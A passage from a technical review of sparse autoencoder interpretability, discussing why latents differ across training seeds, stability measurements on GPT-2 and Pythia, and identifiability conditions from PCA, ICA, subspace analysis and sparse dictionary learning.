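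The choice of measure explains only part of the gap. In the TopK SAEs of *Position*, 83% of matched pairs on Pythia-160M had a similarity above 0.58. Those pairs must average about 0.91 to produce the overall score of 0.82, so most of them would also pass a cutoff of 0.7. The training recipe must therefore matter too. These SAEs had half as many latents as the Pythia SAEs of Paulo and Belrose and were trained on a different part of the network. *Position* also selected the sparsity setting with the highest consistency for each type of SAE. For TopK on Pythia this was k = 20, the smallest value tried. Paulo and Belrose had already found that fewer latents and smaller k both increase overlap.

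Dead latents may explain why the ranking of ReLU and TopK reversed. The ReLU SAEs in *Position* had many latents that were almost never active. Training has little influence on the direction of such a latent, so its similarity to its best match in another run is close to chance, or about 0.15 for 16,384 random directions in 768 dimensions. Enough of these latents would lower the average even if the others matched well. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* filters out latents whose encoder and decoder directions barely align, partly for this reason. *Position* also does not hold sparsity constant when comparing the two SAE types.

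Decoder similarity may also be the wrong thing to measure. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues prove in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) that latents from two perfectly reconstructing SAEs can have identical decoder directions without ever being active on the same input, or perpendicular directions with identical activations. For instance, two runs might each split a general latent into two latents that keep its direction and each cover part of its inputs. A latent from one run could then have a decoder similarity of 1 with a latent from the other that is active on entirely different inputs.

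Their alternative to one-to-one pairing weights each latent by its share of the SAE's total squared activation. It distributes that weight over latents in the other SAE to minimise the total mismatch, with a small penalty that keeps the distribution smooth. One latent can thus correspond to several. In an idealised case of absorption, the fraction of the general latent's weight that goes to the absorbing latent equals the fraction of the general latent's squared activation that was absorbed.

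Researchers can also compare two latents by their effects on the network. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) recommends reporting how many matched pairs have similar effects on the output when removed, as well as how many have similar directions. In the image model DINOv2, a larger share of pairs passed such a test in layer 11 than in layer 6.

### Ninety-six runs on one layer

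Estimating how often a latent recurs across training runs takes more than two runs. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated this in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* by training 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2. Each SAE had 16,384 latents, with 64 active per token. All were trained on the same billion tokens in the same order, and only their starting weights differed.

They took one SAE as the anchor and searched the other 95 for a match to each of its latents, meaning a latent whose decoder direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the anchor latent's. They estimated each anchor latent's reappearance probability as the fraction of the 95 SAEs that contained a match. The average was about 75%. They called a latent unstable if its probability was at most 5% and stable if it was at least 95%, which made 9.8% of latents unstable and 52.2% stable.

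Their rule allows several anchor latents to match the same latent in another run, but one-to-one matching identified almost the same set of matched latents. The shares of stable and unstable latents do vary with the setup. In their comparison of models and layers, the same layer and dictionary size have 8.0% unstable and 44.7% stable latents.

| SAE on GPT-2 layer 7 | Active latents | Variance explained | Unstable | Stable |
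|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 3.8% | 60.2% |

ReLU SAEs were the most stable here, as Paulo and Belrose had found, but they also explained less of the variance. Gerasimov and colleagues added a training signal for latents at risk of dying, so dead latents probably had less influence than in *Position*.

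Unstable latents tended to respond to the spelling of words, while stable latents more often represented a phrase, a grammatical role or a topic. An automated pipeline described unstable latents with phrases such as 'the substring "Tor" at the start of words'. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the better explanations for unstable latents and 11% of those for stable ones. GPT-5 classified latents as stable or unstable from the explanations alone with 88% accuracy, on a test set of 100.

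Unstable latents also contributed less to the reconstruction. Gerasimov and colleagues set randomly chosen latents to zero, removing four unstable latents for every stable one because unstable latents are active less often (on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44%). Removing stable latents still reduced the explained variance far more, and it did far more damage to GPT-2's next-token predictions when the researchers fed the reconstruction back into the network. The unstable latents' lower frequency cannot explain the difference, because the unstable latents removed had about 1.6 times as many activations in total as the stable ones.

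As a control, they trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. Few latents were stable over a wide range of similarity cutoffs, so neither the shared order of the training data nor the SAE's design is enough to make runs agree. Automated explanations of these latents could still score highly, so a high score is no evidence that a latent would recur in another run.

### What a cutoff of 0.7 can detect

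Gerasimov and colleagues interpret the unstable latents as different bases for the same region of activation space. If they are right, seed dependence would be direct evidence that the axes inside a multidimensional feature can be chosen freely. But their matching rule cannot detect this freedom in the simplest case.

A cosine similarity of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of 45.6 degrees. If two runs each tile an evenly filled circle with n evenly spaced latents, each latent is at most 180/n degrees from its nearest counterpart in the other run. With four latents, this maximum is 45 degrees, so every latent has a match in every other run. The study would therefore classify all four as stable, even though their orientation around the circle is arbitrary.

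With seven latents, the worst possible match has a similarity of 0.90 and the average is 0.97. The average similarity that *Position* uses would therefore also miss a free angle. Comparing the whole group would reveal it, because all seven latents would have turned by the same amount.

Free rotations are easier to detect in subspaces with more dimensions. Suppose an SAE represents an m-dimensional subspace with an opposing pair of latents for each of m perpendicular axes, and each run chooses the axes at random. A latent from one run finds a match in another if at least one of its coordinates on the other run's axes is 0.7 or more in size. The chance of this falls as m grows:

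| Dimensions of the subspace | Chance of a match at 0.7 |
|---|---|
| 2 | 100% |
| 3 | 90% |
| 4 | 75% |
| 6 | 48% |
| 10 | 16% |
| 15 | 4% |

If the choice of axes were completely free, these dictionaries would have latents below the 5% cutoff only in subspaces of about 15 dimensions or more. Extra latents would raise the chance of a match, so the subspace would have to be even larger. The weekday circle needs only two dimensions and the colour surface three. In subspaces of three to 14 dimensions, free axes would put latents in the middle 38%, which the comparisons between stable and unstable latents mostly leave out.

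The conference abstract of *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* recommends stability as a "practical faithfulness filter". At this cutoff, the filter can reject latents that depend heavily on the seed, but it would accept a circle's latents however they are rotated. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that the size and membership of their groups depend on both cutoffs. Raising the similarity cutoff makes more latents unstable in every type of SAE they tested.

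### A shared subspace without a free basis

The evidence for basis ambiguity comes from the directions of the unstable latents taken together. Gerasimov and colleagues measured how many dimensions these directions occupy using the effective rank. This is computed from the singular values, which measure how far a set of directions extends along each of its main axes. If p₁, p₂, … are the singular values divided by their sum, then

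effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ)

The effective rank equals the number of dimensions if the directions are spread equally across all of them, and is smaller if a few axes dominate. For samples of equal size, it was 59% to 65% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions for unstable latents and about 80% for stable ones.

The unstable latents have an effective rank of about 450 to 500 and the stable ones about 620, compared with about 618 for 768 random directions in the same space. The unstable latents are somewhat concentrated, but they still spread over more than half the space, far more than any one concept would need. That region could contain dozens of separate subspaces of 15 or more dimensions, each with free axes, but the effective rank of the whole set is not enough to determine whether it does.

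The region is also similar in different runs. The main axes of one run's unstable latents capture nearly as much of another run's unstable latents. Some of this agreement would occur by chance, since a random 450-dimensional subspace captures on average 59% of any set of directions in 768 dimensions. Stronger evidence comes from a linear classifier trained to recognise unstable latents in one run, which did about as well in another. Its F1 scores were roughly 0.67 to 0.73, while labelling every latent unstable would score only about 0.18.

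These results show that the unstable latents come from a recognisable part of the space in every run, but not that the runs use different bases for it. If text contains far more word fragments than the SAE has latents available for them, and the network represents each fragment along its own fixed direction, each run might learn a different selection of fragments. Few individual latents would recur, but the subspace would, because every selection comes from the same set of fragments. The descriptions of the unstable latents, which mention fragments such as "Tro", "wr" and "cran", fit this explanation at least as well as they fit the idea that each run uses a different basis.

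The occasional matches could help separate the two explanations. If each run learns a subset of a fixed pool, an unstable latent that reappears should have a similarity close to 1, because both runs have learned the same fragment. If runs learn random axes in a large subspace, most matches should only just exceed 0.7.

*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) states the basis explanation more cautiously, suggesting only that an approximate freedom in the choice of basis can remain within a group of latents that are active together. The paper predicts, without measuring it, that initialisation and regularisation affect agreement on single directions within such a group more than agreement on the subspace.

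### The toy model's reappearance rate

Gerasimov and colleagues also built a toy model to test whether a shared low-dimensional subspace is enough to make latents unstable. It had 100 true features in 32 dimensions. Eighty pointed in generic directions, and the other 20 lay in the same plane. Each data point was the sum of eight features, each with strength one. When they trained TopK SAEs on these data from several seeds, the 80 generic features reappeared almost every time, but the 20 in the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time.

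If the SAE places many latents in the plane, arbitrary angles cannot explain why so few reappear in another run. With 20 latents at random angles, the chance that none lies within 45.6 degrees of a given direction is only 0.3%, so nearly every latent should reappear.

However, two random directions in a plane have a 25% chance of lying within 45.6 degrees of each other (91 degrees out of 360), so the 25% rate is what we would expect if each run placed only one latent in the plane. Alternatively, the latents may lie partly outside the plane. If two latents agree perfectly within the plane but are unrelated outside it, their cosine similarity equals the share of their squared length that lies inside, so they would match only if that share were at least 70%.

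In the appendix, the similarity between subspaces from different seeds is "clearly above" a random baseline. This is evidence of a shared region, but the similarity could exceed such a baseline even if the latents had large components outside the plane, so it does not show that the latents form alternative bases for the plane.

Another experiment in the appendix suggests that the data contain information about the true directions. The researchers took data points on which exactly one unstable latent was active and subtracted the contributions of all the other latents. They then clustered the remaining vectors and replaced the unstable decoder directions with the cluster centres, which brought the directions considerably closer to the true ones. The method requires knowing the number of true features in the plane, and it did not improve reconstruction after they retrained the encoder. But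 if the true directions can be partly recovered from the data, the SAE lacks them at least partly because of the objective or the training, not because of a limit on what the data determine.

The researchers use the toy model to present basis ambiguity as one concrete mechanism for seed dependence in language models. They state that they have not proved that it produces every unstable latent.

### Local minima and weak training signals

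Paulo and Belrose attribute seed dependence to the SAE's loss function, which has many local minima where different runs can get stuck. In GPT-2, the unstable fraction fell early in training, was 9.8% after one billion tokens, and levelled off near 8% after 10 billion. Unfinished training therefore explains little of the remaining instability. The plateau does not rule out local minima, because a run stuck in one would stay there even with more training.

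A theorem by Ghosh and colleagues makes the same distinction. Dictionaries trained on different amounts of data are guaranteed to converge to the same latents as the data grow only if training finds a best solution and all best solutions have the same latents. Comparing the full training losses of the GPT-2 runs, as described earlier, could help show which condition fails.

The comparison between types of SAE is indirect evidence against exact rotational symmetry as the main cause. By the symmetry argument given earlier, if a rotation leaves the data distribution unchanged, rotating the latents in the same way does not change any sparsity penalty computed from the codes. If such symmetry were the main cause, ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty should also have many unstable latents, but only 0.3% were unstable. Two things could hide the effect, however. An L1 penalty encourages finer tiling, which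 makes matches at the 0.7 threshold more likely. These SAEs also explained less of the variance, so they may have left out the regions where TopK SAEs disagree.

The TopK and JumpReLU SAEs both explained 90.2% of the variance, with 80 and 93 active latents respectively, but 11.8% of the TopK latents were unstable, compared with 3.8% of the JumpReLU latents. Lower reconstruction quality therefore cannot explain the difference, and most of the TopK SAE's instability comes from how it was trained, not from the data alone. The unstable fraction of TopK latents also more than doubled as k rose from 32 to 80. This would be expected if spare active latents let a TopK SAE reconstruct the same input in several ways, though a larger k also lets it represent weaker features.

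Gerasimov and colleagues trained TopK SAEs with more weight on errors in directions where the activations vary little. This reduced the unstable fraction but made ordinary reconstruction much worse. A rotation that preserves the data also preserves the variances used to compute the weights, so the new loss has the same symmetry as the old one, and exact rotational freedom should have remained. The improvement instead suggests that ordinary training barely constrains some latents because changing them hardly affects the error, which is also consistent with the masking results.

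### Rare features and dictionary size

A feature can provide a weak training signal because it is rare or because it adds little when present. In *Position*'s TopK SAEs, the average similarity between matched latents rose from 0.51 for the rarest group to 0.96 for the most frequent. Paulo and Belrose also found that the most frequently active latents tended to recur across runs, although some orphans were active more often than latents shared by every run.

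A shortage of examples probably doesn't fully explain the unstable latents in GPT-2. The average unstable latent was active on 0.18% of tokens, or about 1.8 million times per billion tokens. Some of these latents could be very rare, but the typical one probably had enough data for training to settle on a direction if the loss had strongly favoured one.

A larger dictionary can increase or reduce agreement between runs. If there are too few latents, each run may learn a different selection of features, so adding latents should increase agreement. If there are too many, several latents may represent the same feature almost equally well, so adding more should reduce agreement. *Position* produced the second case with synthetic data. For SAEs with 160 latents and 80 true features, the best matches to the true features had an average similarity of 0.95, but the similarity between two SAEs was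 only 0.77. The data contained no multidimensional features, so spare latents can cause disagreement without them.

The synthetic test of too few latents is less informative, because much of the apparent recovery could be chance. With 80 latents for 800 features in 20 dimensions, the latents had a similarity of 0.74 to the true features and 0.62 between runs. But 800 directions crowd a 20-dimensional space so much that a random vector would typically have a similarity of about 0.67 to the nearest one, and two random dictionaries would have a similarity of roughly 0.5.

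In language models, Gerasimov and colleagues found both patterns. The table gives the unstable fraction of TopK latents for dictionaries of three sizes.

| Model and layer | 16,384 latents | 32,768 latents | 65,536 latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 4 | 21.9% | 16.1% | 8.8% |
| GPT-2, layer 10 | 3.1% | 3.5% | 4.0% |
| Pythia-160M, layer 7 | 6.2% | 9.6% | 46.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 7 | 4.2% | 2.7% | 2.1% |
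| Gemma 2 2B, layer 18 | 0.5% | 0.8% | 2.0% |

Having too few latents could explain why quadrupling the dictionary removed more than half of the instability in layer 4 of GPT-2, but not why nearly half of the latents in the largest dictionary for layer 7 of Pythia were unstable. No single cause explains every row, and a free choice of basis inside multidimensional features does not predict that the trend would reverse between layers of the same model.

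### A dictionary pooled from many runs

If unstable latents contribute so little, most of them should be replaceable. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents of several independently trained SAEs, leaving out near-duplicates, which they defined as latents with a similarity of at least 0.7 to one already in the pool. They then built new SAEs from the 16,384 latents with the highest reappearance probability and trained these SAEs for about two million more tokens.

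The new SAEs explained almost as much variance as the original ones, with far fewer unstable latents. Their scores on standard benchmarks were also similar. Scores rose slightly for probing with a single latent, from 0.656 to 0.673, and for automated interpretability, from 0.818 to 0.850, but fell slightly on two tests of targeted interventions. SAEs built from the latents with the lowest reappearance probability did much worse, even compared with SAEs trained from random weights for the same two million tokens.

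The original and pooled dictionaries thus reconstruct about equally well while containing different latents. Either a free basis or a choice among many weak features could produce this near-tie, so the result does not identify the cause. The researchers restrict the result to this construction. They needed several trained SAEs to build the pool, and they do not claim that a single training run could achieve the same stability without a tradeoff.

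The additional training partly undid the selection. In one example, every chosen latent started with a reappearance probability of at least about 30%, but some fell below that after training. The objective can therefore move a dictionary towards less reproducible directions even from a stable starting point, which suggests that poor initialisation is not the only cause of unstable latents.

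## Statistical conditions that make a basis unique

If a rotation leaves the distribution of the data unchanged, applying it to an SAE's features leaves the SAE's loss unchanged too, so only some asymmetry in the data can single out one basis. Long before SAEs existed, statisticians worked out which asymmetries are sufficient, using other models that represent data as sums of unknown directions.

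### Unequal variances

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the data vary most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variance, and so on. These axes are unique only if the variances differ. The variance on the weekday circle is the same in every direction (1/2 for a circle of radius one), so PCA can return any pair of perpendicular axes.

Suppose instead the text mentions Monday twice as often as any other day. The variance is then 0.55 along the line through Monday and 0.44 at right angles to it, so PCA returns an axis through Monday. But this axis reflects how often the text mentions Monday, so training text with different day frequencies would move it.

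PCA also fails when the directions it should find are not perpendicular. If two unrelated concepts have directions 45 degrees apart, at most one of them can be a principal axis, however much their variances differ.

Factor analysis, a related model, writes the data as x = As + noise, where the entries of s are independent Gaussian variables with variance one. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (2023) notes that "factor rotation" makes A impossible to determine, but that this need not matter to someone who only wants the subspace. *Indeterminacy in Generative Models* (2022) states that the undetectable linear changes to s are exactly those that leave the standard Gaussian distribution unchanged, namely rotations and reflections.

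### Independent sources

Independent component analysis (ICA) assumes that the data x equal As, where A is an invertible matrix and the entries of s, called sources, are statistically independent. It looks for a linear transformation of x whose outputs are as independent as possible. Whitening first rescales the data so that every direction has variance one, which leaves only a rotation unknown.

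*Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) states the uniqueness theorem, which goes back to Pierre Comon's 1994 work. If no source is constant and at most one is Gaussian, any linear transformation that makes the outputs independent recovers the sources, up to their order and scale.

Gaussian sources are an exception because the joint density of two of them is proportional to exp(−(s₁² + s₂²)/2), which depends only on the distance from the origin. The coordinates therefore remain independent after any rotation. Rotating other sources makes them dependent, which ICA can detect. It often does this using kurtosis, the average fourth power of a centred variable divided by the square of its variance. A Gaussian has a kurtosis of 3, and mixing independent sources in equal parts moves the kurtosis towards that value.

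| Data in the plane | Kurtosis on the original axes | After a 45-degree turn |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly filled square | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| Gaussian cloud | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Even circle | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Seven weekdays | 1.5 | 1.5 |

ICA can recover the square's axes because kurtosis is furthest from 3 along them. On the circle, kurtosis is the same at every angle, as it is in the Gaussian cloud, but for a different reason. The circle's coordinates are not independent at any angle, whereas the Gaussian cloud's are independent at every angle. The circle's coordinates, cosine and sine, are uncorrelated, but the average of cos² × sin² is 1/8, while independence would require 1/4.

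If a distribution in the plane is rotationally symmetric but not Gaussian, no pair of axes gives independent coordinates. If one pair did, every rotated pair would too, and by the uniqueness theorem, this is possible only for Gaussian sources.

ICA can still find axes for some features that Engels and colleagues would call irreducible, because their definition considers only rotations. Two independent sources along directions 45 degrees apart could count as irreducible, although a linear transformation that isn't a rotation would separate them. Allowing other invertible linear transformations doesn't help with the circle, because they all turn it into an ellipse, whose coordinates are also dependent.

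The clusters at the seven weekdays don't give PCA or kurtosis-based ICA a preferred angle either, although an SAE with seven latents does have one. Seven evenly spaced points have the same average as a uniform circle for every power of a coordinate up to the sixth. The average seventh power is the first to depend on the angle, and it varies only between −0.016 and 0.016.

### Independent groups of coordinates

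Independent subspace analysis (ISA) requires independence between groups of coordinates but allows dependence within each group. For example, if weekday and month vary independently and each is represented by a circle, ISA should return two planes, one for each circle.

Independent subspace analysis leaves the axes within each subspace undetermined. *Real and Complex Independent Subspace Analysis by Generalized Variance* explains that the method can recover the subspaces only up to their order and an invertible linear transformation within each. Whitening the data reduces this transformation to a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection.

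The groups themselves are unique only if they can't be divided further. Otherwise, the weekday and month planes could be merged into one four-dimensional group and still satisfy the definition. *Towards a general independent subspace analysis* (Theis, 2006) introduced irreducible components for this purpose and allowed them to have different dimensions. *Uniqueness of linear factorizations into independent subspaces* (Gutch and Theis, 2012) proved that the decomposition into such components is unique up to trivial changes if the data have finite covariance. Several Gaussian components still need separate treatment because their axes can rotate, as in ICA.

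For the weekday circle, independence can therefore identify the plane and its dimension, but not a Monday axis. An algorithm may still return definite axes. *Separation Theorem for Independent Subspace Analysis with Sufficient Conditions* (2006) proves that, under certain conditions, independent subspaces can be found by running ordinary ICA and then grouping the resulting coordinates. The conditions hold for two-dimensional sources that look the same after a 90-degree turn, including points spread evenly around a circle. The ICA step returns two axes in each plane at an arbitrary angle, and the grouping step puts them together because they are dependent.

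ISA is difficult to apply to a language model's activations. It requires that the dimensions of all the concepts add up to no more than the dimension of the activation space, which rules out superposition. It also requires the concepts to be independent, but concepts such as December and snow tend to appear together in ordinary text, so ISA would have to put them into one component.

Independence also fails to separate concepts that exclude each other. Suppose each dog breed has its own direction and every input mentions at most one breed. The coordinates are dependent because a nonzero value for one breed forces the others to be zero. ISA might therefore return a single large subspace. The breed directions are still easy to see because all the data lie along them, and methods based on sparsity can use this structure.

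### Sparse codes and their dictionaries

Sparse dictionary learning assumes that each data point is a combination of at most k atoms from an unknown dictionary. The set of atoms used for a point is called its support. Recovering both the codes and the dictionary requires conditions on the atoms and on which supports occur.

The *spark condition* requires that no two different codes with at most k nonzero entries produce the same point, or equivalently that every set of 2k atoms is linearly independent. David Donoho and Michael Elad introduced the term "spark" in 2003 for the smallest number of atoms in a dictionary that are linearly dependent.

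A simpler condition, called incoherence, limits the similarity between atoms. If no two atoms have an absolute cosine similarity above μ, then any 2k of them are independent as long as

(2k − 1)μ < 1

For k = 2, this requires μ < 1/3, the same threshold that Bhalla and colleagues use in their capture theorem for a plane.

Both conditions rule out surplus latents on the weekday circle. For k ≥ 2, the spark condition allows at most two atoms per plane, because any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent. A dictionary with seven weekday latents therefore violates it.

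If the dictionary is unknown, the data must also contain sufficiently varied supports. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, prove that, with enough samples from every possible support, any other dictionary of the same size that reconstructs the data with k atoms per point contains the same atoms, up to order and scale. The other dictionary does not itself have to satisfy the spark condition. The argument has three steps:

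1. Inputs that share a support of k atoms span a k-dimensional subspace.
2. A second dictionary has only finitely many supports. With enough inputs, at least k of them share a support there too, so k atoms of the second dictionary span the same subspace.
3. Two supports with exactly one atom in common span subspaces that intersect in a line. Comparing many supports in this way shows that the two dictionaries have matching atoms.

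The proof needs many samples. With ten atoms, two of them active at a time, there are 45 possible supports (sets of active atoms), and the theorem uses 4,050 samples, or 135 if the codes are random. An SAE with 4,096 latents, 40 of them active at a time, has about 10⁹⁶ possible supports.

Garfinkle and Hillar (2016), in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*, showed that the data need not contain every support. It is enough if, for each atom, the supports that include it share no other atom. For example, suppose nine atoms are arranged in a 3 × 3 grid, and each row and column is a support. Each atom is then the only one shared by its row and its column, so these six supports are enough instead of all 84 possible three-atom supports.

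Their result also allows for noise, with an error in the recovered atoms proportional to the noise. It also covers dictionaries that are somewhat too large. If each atom belongs to only two of these supports, a dictionary with 10% too many atoms must contain at least 90% of the true ones, but this guarantee disappears when the dictionary is twice the true size.

The proof still requires a very large number of samples for each support, though fewer may be enough. *Identifiability of Complete Dictionary Learning* finds that a number of well-spread samples proportional to the number of atoms is enough when the dictionary has as many atoms as dimensions and the codes have a fixed proportion of zeros. This result does not cover most SAE dictionaries, which have more atoms than dimensions.

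The condition on supports fails for a multidimensional feature, however many samples there are. If the dictionary has one atom for the cosine of the weekday and one for the sine, both are active on almost every input that mentions a day, so comparing supports isolates the plane they span but not a line within it. Replacing the two atoms with any other pair that spans the plane gives codes that are just as sparse, at least if the codes can have negative entries.

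### Approximate conditions for SAEs

Nelson and colleagues adapt this theory to SAEs, which reconstruct only approximately. Since two runs can learn the same dictionary and still assign different codes, they need a condition on the atoms that makes the codes unique too. The classical choice is the restricted isometry property, which requires every sparse code z to have about the same length as the vector Dz it produces:

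(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

Checking the inequality for every possible support is impractical, so the approximate version checks only combinations that occur in the data. For any two inputs, the inequality must hold for every code that uses only latents active on at least one of them. Two atoms with cosine similarity c satisfy it with δ = |c|. Three atoms in a plane can't satisfy it with δ below 1, because some nonzero code using them produces the zero vector.

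The theorem compares two SAEs with k active latents that both meet this condition with δ < 1 and reconstruct every input with an error of at most ε. It also makes two main assumptions about the codes:

- *Richness.* For every latent, some pairs of inputs share that latent and no other. For any two latents, some pairs of inputs have one each and no latent in common.
- *Diversity.* Among inputs with the same k active latents, the activation values fill a region of positive volume in k dimensions.

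After reordering and sign changes, matched atoms then differ by at most

2(1 + 2/α)η, where η = 2√k ε / (ζ√(1 − δ)) and α = √(1 − (2δ/(1 + δ))²)

The number ζ is larger when the codes are more diverse. The codes satisfy a similar bound, and both bounds shrink to zero as ε does. Like the classical proof, this one matches supports and then compares the latents they share.

An evenly filled circle must violate at least one of these conditions, because rotating the whole SAE gives an equally good solution. Which conditions fail depends on how the SAE represents the circle.

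| Representation of an even circle | Condition that fails |
|---|---|
| Two axes, with codes of either sign | Richness, because the latents always occur together |
| Four one-sided latents in opposing pairs | Isometry, because opposite points use opposing directions |
| Many latents, two active per point | Isometry, because two inputs can use three or more directions in the plane |
| Many latents, one active per point | Low error, because a finite number of directions misses part of the circle |

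Adding latents doesn't fix the last case, because it makes neighbouring directions more similar. This pushes δ towards 1, and the error that the theorem permits then shrinks faster than the actual error.

The two-axis representation also violates the diversity assumption, because the pairs (cos θ, sin θ) form a curve, which has no area. Nelson and colleagues strengthened this assumption after finding a gap in their original proof while formalising it for a computer proof checker. They regard data with fewer degrees of freedom than the code has active latents as pathological, but this is normal for a curved concept, whose intrinsic dimension is smaller than the dimension of its subspace. Variation in intensity can add some of the missing degrees of freedom.

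If the data lie on seven separate rays, one per weekday, and vary in strength along each, an SAE with one latent per ray meets all the conditions. The largest absolute cosine similarity between any two rays is 0.90, so δ = 0.90. But the permitted error is then only about 0.2% of ζ, and ζ can't exceed the length of the code here. Each cluster could therefore be at most about a tenth of a degree wide, much narrower than one would expect in real activations.

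Trained SAEs are also far outside the range of the theorem, which requires

ε ≤ ζ(1 − δ)α / (8√k(α + 2))

With k = 40 and inputs of length one, the right-hand side is at most about 0.007, even for the best possible δ and ζ. The squared errors given earlier for Pythia-160M correspond to a typical error of about 0.4. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee agreement between these SAEs, though it indicates which properties should help.

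### Tests on synthetic and real activations

To test whether those properties help, Nelson and colleagues changed a TopK SAE in three stages. They first allowed negative codes, so that one latent could replace an opposing pair. They then penalized similarity between latents likely to be active together, to improve the isometry condition. Finally, they added the multistep encoder described earlier.

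All the SAEs had 4,096 latents. The synthetic data were sparse combinations of 4,096 random directions in 768 dimensions, and the real activations came from Pythia-160M and the image model DINOv2. In the table, "codes" is the overlap between the latents active in two runs, and "atoms" is the average absolute cosine similarity after matching.

| SAE | Synthetic: codes | Synthetic: atoms | Pythia: codes | Pythia: atoms | DINOv2: codes | DINOv2: atoms |
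|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.11 | 0.61 | 0.40 | 0.81 | 0.52 | 0.84 |
| With negative codes | 0.49 | 0.94 | 0.63 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| With isometry penalty | 0.49 | 0.93 | 0.53 | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.85 |
| With multistep encoder | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.81 |

On the synthetic data, allowing negative codes made the dictionaries similar, but the codes still differed. The one-step encoder caused much of this difference. When the researchers computed codes from the same dictionaries using orthogonal matching pursuit, a standard algorithm that selects atoms one at a time, the overlap between codes rose from 0.49 to 0.91. The multistep encoder eliminated the remaining difference.

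On real activations, the multistep encoder gave the least agreement between runs, despite its lower reconstruction error. Besides the optimisation problem mentioned earlier, Nelson and colleagues suggest that the dictionaries may be too small. Another possibility is that the synthetic data meet the richness assumption by construction, while real activations may contain multidimensional features that violate it. These experiments can't show which explanation is right, because nobody knows the true features of Pythia or DINOv2.

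The isometry penalty lowered the overlap between codes on Pythia but raised it on DINOv2. Even if it worked perfectly, it would not determine the axes of a multidimensional feature. It favours perpendicular atoms, which narrows the choice from all pairs that span a plane to perpendicular pairs, but a perpendicular pair can still be rotated to any angle within the plane.

### Features that rarely occur together

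*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2025) defines identifiability in a way that allows feature splitting. The data are written as X = HV, where the rows of V are features and H contains nonnegative codes. V is ε-identifiable if the features in every other permitted factorisation fall into separate groups, and a positive combination of the features in each group recovers one feature of V, up to a small error. V is then the smallest set of features that explains the data, and larger dictionaries only split its features.

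They prove that such a V exists under four conditions:

- Each input contains at most a fixed number of features.
- A feature is reasonably strong on average when it is present.
- The feature directions are nearly perpendicular.
- No feature occurs on more than a small fraction of another feature's inputs. This fraction must be far below 1/√n, where n is the number of features.

The limit on co-occurrence is strict. With 16,384 features, the limit of 1/√n is about 0.8%, so a word that shares even 1% of its occurrences with another concept would violate the condition. In simulations with 256 features in 48 dimensions, Chen and colleagues found that their training method recovered far fewer features as co-occurrence approached 1/√n, which is 1/16 in this case. The threshold seems to matter for training as well as for the proof.

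The coordinates of a plane occur together far more often than this limit allows. The cosine and sine latents are both active on nearly all weekday inputs, and even with opposing pairs, each latent shares half its inputs with each of its two neighbours. The theorem also excludes child concepts that always appear with their parent, so it does not apply to the letter latents that show absorption.

The definition is also weaker than a researcher would usually want, because it guarantees that the latents of a larger dictionary fall into groups but does not specify which latents belong together.

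### What an optimal dictionary must satisfy

In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Dorrell (2026) asks what must be true of any dictionary that minimises reconstruction error plus an L1 penalty. He does not assume how the data arose, but he does assume nonnegative codes and an encoder that finds the best code for every input.

The condition on two latents uses the second latent's activation, shifted to have mean zero and rescaled to equal −1 when that latent is off. Across the inputs where the first latent is off, −cos θ must lie between the smallest and largest of these rescaled values, where θ is the angle between the two latents' directions. Otherwise, a small change to the codes and dictionary would lower the loss.

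Two independent, rarely active latents satisfy this condition at any angle, because one covers its full range while the other is off. Strongly correlated latents can also satisfy it if each sometimes takes extreme values while the other is off. But if a child latent is active only with its parent, its rescaled value is always −1 when the parent is off. The condition then holds only if cos θ = 1, meaning the two latents point in the same direction. This extends the explanation of absorption based on sparsity and hierarchy to any nonzero angle between parent and child.

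Dorrell tested an SAE trained on GPT-2 small and found no violations among the about 14 million pairs formed by its 3,700 sufficiently active latents. He did find violations when he applied the same SAE to other layers, to French and German text, and to code. The test can therefore detect that an SAE no longer fits the data, but passing it doesn't prove that the dictionary is unique, because the condition is necessary but not sufficient.

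By the earlier symmetry argument, the condition can't select an angle on an even circle.

When an SAE's dictionary is wide enough, the best solution needs one latent for each ray of data starting from the SAE's learned offset (inputs very close to the offset need none). If the loss is the squared error plus 2λ times the L1 norm, adding a latent can lower the loss whenever some input has a reconstruction error of length greater than λ.

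When the data are seven exact weekday points and each has its own latent, every error has length λ, and adding more latents doesn't help. When the data are spread evenly around a circle, the best code for a point halfway between two latents, at an angle a from each, leaves an error of length λ/cos a, which is always greater than λ. No finite dictionary is therefore optimal, although with 32 latents this error exceeds λ by only 0.5%. Clusters with some width would also favour extra latents, so this objective would not single out exactly seven directions in real data.

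### Coordinates on a curved region

On a curved region, the goal is to recover coordinates, such as a colour's hue and lightness, instead of directions. Nonlinear ICA is a method for recovering independent sources from data, on the assumption that a smooth invertible function of those sources produced the data. By the impossibility theorem described earlier, independence alone is not enough to identify the sources uniquely, as Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen had already shown in 1999.

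Their argument uses a construction that works for almost any continuous data. Take two measured coordinates, x₁ and x₂, and define

- u₁ as the fraction of inputs with a smaller x₁, and
- u₂ as the fraction with a smaller x₂ among inputs with the same x₁.

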